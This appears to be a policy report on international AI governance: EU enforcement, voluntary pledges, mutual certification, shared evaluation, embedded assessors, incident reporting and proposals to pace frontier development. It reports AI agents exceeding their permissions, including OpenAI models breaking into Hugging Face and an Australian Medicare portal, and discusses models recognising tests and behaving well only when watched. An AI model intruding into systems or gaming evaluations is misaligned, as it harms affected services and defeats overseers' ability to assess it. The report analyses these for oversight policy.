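The three governments could guard against both problems by spending part of the saving on a second core assessment and choosing the evaluators themselves. Two independent teams would find the flaw 91% of the time, and the total cost would be $11 million, still less than $15 million. In practice, teams that use the same tests tend to miss the same flaws, so both the loss from recognition and the gain from a second team would be smaller. Each government could also keep the right to suspend a certificate when new evidence appears.

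### What the EU enforces

The EU's AI Act is the strongest set of common rules in force for general-purpose models, because it covers 27 countries and carries fines. It applies to models that can generate language and took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train, according to guidelines described in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Developers must document these models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose a systemic risk. Their developers must also address dangers such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

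These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not investigate or punish anyone for another year, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and access to models, order corrective measures, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). For models already on the market when the duties began, enforcement starts in August 2027. The rules for high-risk systems have been postponed to December 2027, or to August 2028 where the AI is part of a regulated product, but this does not affect these duties or their enforcement.

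The Commission has few staff for the powers it holds. Its unit for evaluating models had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Commission also depends on what companies tell it. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped steer the AI Act through, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

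The Act states duties in general terms, and a Code of Practice sets out how developers can meet them. Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code with input from more than 1,000 companies, academics and other parties, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose models, and its chapter on safety and security is for the few whose models pose a systemic risk. Signing is voluntary and creates no new legal obligations, according to the law firm Paul Weiss. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and find another way to prove that it does.

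*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the leading Chinese developers are not on the list.

The Act and the Code cover the principle and much of the standard, and they give the Commission the power to test. But they do not create a certificate for general-purpose models. A developer explains to the Commission how it complies, and the Commission can challenge the explanation. Japan and the United Kingdom therefore have no European certificate to recognise, even if they trust European regulators.

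### Who can afford to comply

David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, objects that safety rules favour large firms. In November 2026 he attacked Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's plan for US legislation, which includes compulsory risk assessments and independent audits. Sacks called it regulatory capture, meaning that an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage. He argued that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs but the makers of many small, custom models cannot (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI leaders beg*).

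The figures support his argument. Certifying Heron without mutual recognition would cost 1.5% of the budget of a developer that spends $1 billion on a model, but 75% of the budget of one that spends $20 million. The European fines can also fall harder on smaller companies. For a company with a turnover of €50 million, the maximum fine of €15 million is 30% of turnover, compared with 3% for a giant, although the Commission has to keep fines proportionate.

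Mutual recognition would partly solve this by cutting the small developer's cost from 75% to 35% of its budget. Governments could do more by charging for assessments in proportion to revenue, or by paying for small firms' assessments with a levy on large ones.

Much of the dispute is about where to set the compute threshold. The bill that Sacks criticised uses the same threshold as the EU, 10^25 operations. He considers that about 100 times too low for today's frontier, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). In an October post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he allowed that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. A fixed threshold covers more firms every year as compute gets cheaper. But developers also learn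 to get more capability from the same compute, so a model at the threshold today can do more than one at the threshold two years ago.

Safety advocates reply that smaller models can be dangerous too, especially those that anyone can download and alter, as VandeHei and Allen note. If that is right, exempting small developers altogether would leave potentially dangerous models unassessed, and paying for their assessments would be better.

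In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) shares some of Sacks's suspicion. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it down, and he questions whether the industry should police itself. But he thinks that leaving a handful of companies to compete without restraint is "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". His argument is a reason to keep developers from writing the standard, but not a reason to go without one.

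### Voluntary promises from Seoul to Paris

Outside the EU, the common rules are voluntary. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025 that defined the level of risk the company considered intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below that level.

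Compliance has been mixed. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks by the end of 2025, ten months after the deadline. Zhipu, the best-known Chinese signatory, was not among them. Each company chose its own thresholds, so two companies could keep the same promise with very different levels of care. No one could penalise a company that missed the deadline.

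In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large democratic economies, published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI as part of its Hiroshima process. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, opened a reporting framework in which companies answer a common set of questions about how they follow the code, such as how they identify risks and test their models. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The OECD publishes the answers, so readers can compare them, but the reports can't replace certificates because nobody tests whether the answers are true.

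The newest of these instruments is the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security of 9 November 2026, which President Macron of France presented as the Paris Call. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine signatory states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine signatory companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia. The earlier version in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but includes a tenth company, Sakana AI.

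The signatories made three commitments:

- **A common framework for evaluation and risk management.** They will work on shared technical standards and testing tools, publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and set up a public repository for them.
- **Responsibility for every party according to its role.** Developers will disclose the capabilities, limitations and known risks of their models, and will build in ways to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. Governments recognise that the law should make clear who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage across borders.
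- **Information sharing and early warning.** They will share warnings of serious incidents and look at whether they need a new mechanism for doing so. Governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels and protection from retaliation.

The declaration covers training and internal use, which is an advance on rules that apply only at release, but its wording is loose elsewhere. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices, so a developer that allows little outside testing today could claim that it already complies. The declaration has no deadlines or penalties and creates no body to monitor it. Its signatories also promise strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities have "established or recognized". The word "recognized" leaves room for mutual recognition, but the promise requires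 little in a country whose authorities have no such standards.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA considers the declaration weak, and notes that it sets no shared limits on risk.

The table shows which of the better-known developers signed each instrument. For the Seoul commitments it includes companies that joined later.

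| Developer | Seoul commitments, 2024 | EU Code, 2025 | Paris Declaration, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon, Google | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | Yes | Safety chapter only | No |
| Meta, Zhipu | Yes | No | No |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot | No | No | No |

Seven of the nine companies that signed the declaration in Paris had already signed the EU Code, which is more detailed and backed by a law. The declaration therefore mostly added promises from companies that had already accepted stricter ones. The developers of the strongest open-weight models have signed neither.

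### The Manchester Compact and the lowest common level

The British government wants to bring in the countries that were missing in Paris. It takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, in 2027, and hopes to agree a Manchester Compact on AI there. The plan in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published on 30 November, has four guardrails:

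- AI systems do what people want, and people can notice when something goes wrong and intervene.
- Developers are open about risks with governments and the public, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

All four are principles. The government promised that AISI would publish details of new international standards "for discussion" before the G20 meeting in Miami. AISI's paper of October 2026, which sets out the technical practices it considers most urgent, is the closest thing to a preview. In it, the institute says it hopes to help establish best practice that could later inform formal standards, and that it does not seek to impose requirements on developers. Even a successful Compact would therefore start with governments agreeing on what to measure.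 The prime minister, Andy Burnham, also offered other countries the use of AISI's expertise, which could help those without their own evaluators.

Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, endorsed Burnham's call within hours, although Google had not signed in Paris. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reports that Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI also signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible development that a British foundation drafted. The companies seem more willing than the two leading governments to sign general statements. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead through the G20 but needs both the United States and China to join.

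One objection to the Compact is that, because the G20 works by consensus, common rules would sink to the lowest level acceptable to everyone. Any member can block a demanding text, and the US government has ruled out compulsory licences at home. The earlier instruments only partly support this objection. The Paris Declaration is vague even though the two most reluctant powers did not sign it, so their resistance during negotiations cannot fully explain its vagueness. Meta and a Chinese developer signed the more specific Seoul commitments, but only because every company could set its own limits.

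A weak common rule can still be worth having. Suppose nine laboratories each have a 99% chance of containing a dangerous model, and a tenth, outside the agreement, has a 50% chance. If their failures are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is about 46%. If all ten instead accept a weaker rule that gives each a 95% chance, that chance rises to 60%. The weaker rule makes the overall chance worse if it gives each laboratory less than about a 92% chance.

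The nine careful laboratories need not lower their standards, because governments can treat the common rule as a minimum and set stricter rules at home, as the EU could continue to do under a Manchester Compact. Mutual recognition makes that harder, because a country that accepts every foreign certificate cannot insist on its own stricter test. The Chicago Convention of 1944 provides a workable compromise for international aviation. States must recognise each other's certificates of airworthiness, but only if the requirements behind them meet or exceed the international minimum. A similar rule for AI would let the EU accept a Japanese assessment of shutdown and still apply its own copyright rules.

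### Certifying governments instead of models

Such a rule requires someone to judge whether a foreign regulator does its job. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation to do this. States would agree on minimum standards for regulating civilian AI, and the organisation would check whether each state had the necessary laws and enforced them. It would certify the state's regulatory system and leave national regulators to inspect companies. Certified states would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified states, and could stop exporting specialised chips and other inputs to those states.

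Under this design, foreign inspectors would not need to see a company's model weights or a government's military systems, which removes one of the main reasons to refuse international oversight. The design also gives states a reason to join, which the voluntary promises lack. Kerry and colleagues object to centralised schemes in general, arguing that no single body can keep up with the technology and that a network of overlapping institutions copes better with failures. This criticism would apply less to an organisation that only audits regulators than to one that inspects models, but the organisation would still have to update its minimum standards as the technology changes.

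Aviation shows that a system for certifying governments can work. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well states oversee their airlines. In 2015 it warned of serious weaknesses in how Thailand certified airlines. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from opening new routes, and the US aviation regulator downgraded Thailand, which prevented Thai airlines from starting flights to the United States. Thailand set up a new regulator and rechecked its airlines' certificates. ICAO lifted its warning in 2017, but the American downgrade lasted until 2025.

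The campaign against money laundering has had similar effects without a treaty. The Financial Action Task Force, a body of about 40 members, reviews countries' laws and puts those with serious gaps on a public "grey list". *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) estimated that listing reduces the capital flowing into a country by 7.6% of its GDP on average. Many governments have changed their laws to meet the task force's standards, but its own 2022 review found that many still did too little to enforce those laws. An AI certifier would also be tempted to count laws, because they are easier to check than the quality of a regulator's tests.

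Keeping out uncertified AI would be harder than keeping out a foreign airline, for two reasons. An airline has to land its planes at an airport that the other state controls, but anyone can download an open-weight model from abroad. It would also be difficult to establish whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design an imported car, so a ban on products designed with such models would miss some of them.

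The other difference is bargaining power. Thailand needed access to Japanese, Korean and American airports far more than those countries needed Thai airlines. In AI, the states most willing to be certified are largely customers of the states that may refuse. If the nine governments that signed in Paris certified each other and shut out uncertified states, they would lose access to the leading American and Chinese models. The threat of exclusion would be much stronger if the United States joined, since it could add its own market and its influence over the supply of chips.

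## Shared testing and incident reports

Governments that will not accept each other's certificates may still compare test results, because recognising a certificate obliges a country to let the model in, while each country can decide how to respond to a result. Suppose a British institute finds that a model completes a simulated cyberattack in 20% of attempts. European regulators might consider that too dangerous and American ones might not, but both could use the figure. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged weather observations during the Cold War on much the same basis.

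Sharing tests also saves work, because once one country has built a test, all the others can use it. But governments disagree about what is worth measuring, and sharing results can intensify rivalry. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leading team cut its precautions when it saw that a rival was close behind.

The main group for this work is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Its members are government institutes and offices from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member.

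### One evaluation, step by step

Two institutes can test the same model and get different results unless they agree on many details. In February 2025, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, as it was then called, studied this problem by examining whether results change with the language of the test and how AI graders compare with human ones. The Network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes the exercise.

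The institutes first chose to test whether a model refuses harmful requests in five categories, including privacy violations and violent crime. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that evaluators define what they want to measure before they run any tests, and check that a test isn't so easy or so hard that all strong models score alike.

The institutes then chose two open-weight models to test, which each institute could run on its own computers. To test a closed model, they would normally have had to send their questions to the developer's servers, where the developer could have read them or changed the model between one institute's run and the next.

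They then agreed on the languages and test settings. The exercise used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, from English and French to Kiswahili and Telugu. Settings can affect results as much as language does. If a model solves a hacking task in 20% of independent attempts, an institute that allows one attempt will report a 20% success rate, while an institute that allows ten and counts the task as solved if any attempt succeeds will report about 89%. NAAIMES advises evaluators to score every model in the same way, but lets them vary the prompts to find the most a model can do.

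Human graders are slow, so institutes often use another AI model to score a model's answers. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 20% of requests in both English and Kiswahili, and the AI grader flags 90% of the harmful answers in English but only 60% in Kiswahili. The institutes would report rates of 18% and 12%, and the model would look safer in Kiswahili because the grader missed more there. In the 2025 exercise, the institutes found that both the models' safeguards and the AI grader's reliability varied. The Network now tells evaluators to check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample.

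The last step is publication. According to the AI Security Institute, Canada's institute favours openness about aims and methods but would withhold sensitive details, such as test questions about biological weapons or ways to bypass safeguards. Withholding some questions also keeps a test useful, because a model trained on published questions can score higher without being more capable. The shared repository promised in the Paris Declaration would therefore have to leave out many of the questions.

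### From joint exercises to common guidance

The Network has run three joint exercises on method.

| Date | Leaders | What they tested | What they learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | One open-weight model, Llama 3.1 405B, on academic knowledge, invented answers and several languages | Small differences in method can change the result |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom | Two open-weight models in ten languages | Safeguards and AI graders are less reliable in some languages |
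| July 2025 | United Kingdom, Singapore, Japan | Agents, meaning AI systems that plan and use tools, on data leaks, fraud and cyberattacks | Agents need testing methods of their own |

The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests. AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists nine participants, which do not include the United States. The exercises are evidence that institutes can work together on testing methods. They are little evidence of whether governments would act on a shared result, because none of them decided whether a company could release a model.

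In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the Network's name and made the United Kingdom its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, says its AI centre will continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network's discussions.

The Network's main product in 2026 is its guidance on automated evaluation, which members completed around their July meeting in Seoul. It covers tests of a model's capabilities in which another program scores the answers, but not tests of safeguards, agents or how a model tends to behave. The members plan to work on agents next, which is urgent because the serious incidents of 2026 involved agents that did things nobody had asked for.

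### Who should do the testing

Government institutes can use classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks, and they do not depend on paying clients. But in Britain and the United States they test frontier models only with the developers' consent. They also compete with the developers for staff.

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed that governments license private regulators to oversee AI developers. A government would set the result it wants, such as a maximum rate of serious failures, and each developer would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways to achieve that result, while the government would audit their work and withdraw licences from those that fell short. A regulator licensed by several countries could satisfy all of them with a single inspection.

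The weakness of Hadfield and Clark's proposal is that the developer picks and pays its own regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, issuers of mortgage securities paid the credit rating agencies, which gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. Hadfield and Clark rely on governments to prevent this, which takes some of the expertise that governments lack. A government could do part of the job fairly cheaply by planting known flaws in a test model and counting how many each private regulator finds. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies that would be choosing a regulator.

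A third option is to place independent evaluators inside the companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model miss risks that arise earlier. It also argues that evaluators need to see the company's procedures, for example to check whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Apollo is an evaluator and gains from wider access, but the Hugging Face break-in supports its argument because it occurred well before the model was final.

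### What Anthropic and OpenAI allow

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving the non-profit METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it lets outsiders see the material and report their conclusions. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require redactions.

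METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

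METR was also free to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the agreements in detail.

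| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Approved staff for six weeks |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; approved employees | A handful of models, with their unedited reasoning; selected internal tests |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for non-public information | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, though not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for non-public information |
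| Other limits on publication | No veto | Nothing from conversations with employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Right to explain the limits | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Of the other two assessors, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and expects to test the company's monitoring again. Goodfire will study how models work internally, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks more like contract work than independent assessment.

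OpenAI can also delay disclosing problems. Its September principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*), and the November agreements provide for disclosure periods. A delay makes sense if attackers could exploit the flaw, but it may also leave other governments exposed without their knowing it.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that evaluators would get "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes researchers who consider the programme far more limited than that, partly because no assessor can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Transluce does not consider its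 own access comparable to an employee's, though it expects a broader assessment in early 2027.

### Whether a foreign government could rely on the results

A government such as Japan's or Kenya's that reads one of these reports gets a conclusion without much of the evidence. It did not choose the evaluator or the questions, and it cannot order the company to disclose more evidence. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but not to any government.

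Such reports are still useful as warnings. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous flaw. Evaluators would raise an alarm in half of the cases where the flaw exists and in 5% of the cases where it does not. An alarm should raise the government's estimate to about 71%, while a clean report should lower it only to about 12%. A cautious government would therefore have good reason to act on an alarm, but little reason to skip its own tests after a clean report.

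Companies could make clean reports more valuable by letting evaluators give the unredacted version to several government institutes in confidence, but more people could then leak trade secrets. The institutes would also have to trust one another, which the Network's joint exercises may help with.

### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI research model got into a restricted statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Without an account or password, it made the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page. According to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026), the model reached both public and non-public files. Three other government systems may also have been affected (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*). OpenAI found no evidence that the model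 had reached individual patients' records, according to *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (EconoTimes, 2026).

The direct harm was small, but news of the incident spread slowly. Most of the following timeline comes from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's statement and press reports.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
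|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The model enters the portal | 0 |
| Mid-August | OpenAI discovers this while reviewing older activity after the Hugging Face break-in | About 58 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 84 |
| 11 September | An official reads the email | 85 |
| 15 September | Services Australia informs the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency | 89 |
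| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | 96 |
| 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the breach public | 97 |

Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, had met Altman earlier in September and said that Altman did not mention the breach. Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report it (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and send a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and texts, shows that officials in Canberra were slow too.

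### What a duty to report would have changed

OpenAI has signed the EU's Code of Practice, under which developers have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the European Commission after learning of it. The Code gives Australia no equivalent right to be told. If Australia had had that right, and the breach had counted as serious, OpenAI would have had to report it by about 20 August, three weeks earlier than it did and before Marles met Altman. Services Australia could then have fixed the weakness sooner, and other countries could have checked their own portals for it.

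Shortening the 58 days in which OpenAI did not know what its model had done would have required a duty to monitor agents while they run, not just a reporting deadline. A deadline would not have sped up the Australian response unless each government also had to name a contact point staffed around the clock. A short first notice, with a fuller report later, would have removed OpenAI's reason for waiting.

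States already have a duty to report incidents in other fields. After the Soviet Union was slow to admit the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, governments agreed a convention that obliges them to notify countries that radiation from an accident could reach. Under the International Health Regulations, a state has 24 hours to tell the World Health Organization about an event that may be an international health emergency. Because these agreements bind states rather than companies, a similar agreement for AI would require the United States to make its developers report incidents to the government, which would then notify other countries, such as Australia. A country could also require every company that sells AI there to report incidents to it directly, which would be quicker but would not cover developers without customers in that country.

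The definition of an incident is harder to settle. A rule limited to serious harm might have excluded the Medicare breach, since the model apparently reached no personal records. But a rule that covers every odd action by an agent would produce so many reports that the important ones would be hard to find. Under the Paris Declaration, published by the Government of the Netherlands, signatories would align how they classify incidents and include warning signs as well as harm. They have not yet written the categories.

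Companies also need a reason to report incidents when doing so hurts them. Suppose an incident costs a company $10 million in lost business and repairs if it is reported or discovered, and outsiders have a 20% chance of discovering it if the company hides it. Hiding it then has an expected cost of only $2 million, so the fine for hiding it would have to exceed $40 million to make reporting cheaper. If the government halved the cost of reporting, for instance by keeping early reports confidential, a fine above $15 million would be enough. However, confidential reports would do little for other countries unless governments shared them.

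### Security, unequal capacity and models that recognise a test

Results about the most dangerous capabilities are the hardest to share. A detailed report that a model can break into a certain type of server would help defenders in every country, but it would also help attackers. An intelligence service that uses the same weakness would prefer that nobody fix it. Institutes can reduce the problem by sharing a score and a general description while withholding the method, but a partner then has to accept the score without checking it. This may work between Britain and Canada but is much less likely to work between the United States and China.

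Testing capacity is also very uneven, and most countries have no institute in the Network. According to the AI Security Institute, France's institute advises evaluators with few resources to first identify the decision a test should inform, then start with light tests that show whether a deeper one is worthwhile. Poorer countries could contribute local expertise to a shared testing programme. For example, Kenyan graders can judge whether an answer in Kiswahili is dangerous better than a British institute can.

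The most awkward technical obstacle is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. Apollo Research and OpenAI have jointly shown that this awareness affects how models behave. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks but recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Evaluators would measure a misbehaviour rate of 0.5%, and running more tests of the same kind would make them more confident in that figure without correcting it.

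Evaluators inside a company can partly get around a model's ability to recognise tests by reading records of real internal use and the model's unedited reasoning, but an institute abroad that has only the released model cannot. Sharing tests can make them easier to recognise, because developers may train later models on the published ones. To limit this, institutes could publish their methods but each keep a private set of new scenarios. A foreign government could not inspect those scenarios, but it would have better reason to believe the results if several institutes reached similar ones using different scenarios.

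## Limits on pace between rivals, and how they could be checked

Governments can use shared tests to learn how dangerous a model is, but the tests don't give anyone more time to make it safe. Slowing development would give them more time, and in 2026 the heads of both Anthropic and OpenAI said they favoured pacing it. Rivals can only agree on a pace if they can measure it and check each other, but the limits that are easiest to check from outside are poor measures of what a model can do.

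### The proposals of 2026

Employees of frontier AI companies called for pacing AI development in an open letter in July 2026. Anthropic's chief executive also called for it on 12 September, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked targets unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, more capable agents that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet.

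Some evidence supports the first concern. The blog Noahpinion describes a project in which Anthropic's models and two human researchers worked on the same open problem in AI safety for five to seven days. The models improved performance by 97% and the humans by 23%.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, companies let independent evaluators work inside them, as Anthropic has since done. Second, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments because some agreements between competitors raise legal problems. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. Training would continue throughout, but companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

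The US government's response was much milder. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use.
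- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An external auditor or evaluator checks it too.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

The accord creates no legal duties and does not limit how fast anyone develops AI. Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

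On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed a US law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier in general. Under the speed limit, the most specific of these, a company that developed a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future ones. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. The government could also block a model's release or internal use if it posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

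Anthropic adopted a shorter wait of 14 days as an experiment. It also postponed the main training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, according to 凤凰网's *ChatGPT四周年，奥特曼急踩超级智能刹车* (2026).

Amodei rejects a complete pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to seek safety talks with China while keeping its export controls on chips, and he supports three related bills, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

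OpenAI published a proposal a few hours after Amodei's second essay. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want laboratories to agree on limits to how intelligent AI may become, with safeguards in place before each increase. They complained that OpenAI has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals keep the same standards. OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its strongest model in September to improve safety, and they said it had lost ground to competitors as a result. The careful developer in the earlier payoff example faces the same problem when its rival is fast.

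### How much time a waiting period would buy

In September, Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. Two groups of researchers estimated how much of that time his waiting period would provide.

| Wait before a new model helps build the next | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay until superintelligence |
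|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |

The first two columns of delays come from Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), and the last from Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026). Both used a model by the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, so their estimates are not independent. Lifland's figures assume that the wait applies to every small improvement. If it applied only to large ones, as Amodei proposes, the delay could be shorter.

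Waiting to use each new model causes only a modest delay because researchers keep using the previous one, which is only slightly worse. Suppose each new model makes research one and a half times as fast as the one before. During a 60-day wait, a laboratory does as much research as the new model would have allowed in 40 days, so it loses only 20 days. Over six generations, it would lose 120 days.

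Postponing a training run has even less effect if other research continues. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though he thinks the model behind this estimate slightly underestimates the delay. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Even if six further generations were each delayed by the full 14 days, the total would be only 84 days.

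Lifland would rather cap the computing power companies may use for AI research, the kind of rule Gan modelled. A cap slows research every day, not only in the weeks after a new model arrives.

### Training compute as a yardstick

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. For a large language model, a common approximation is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

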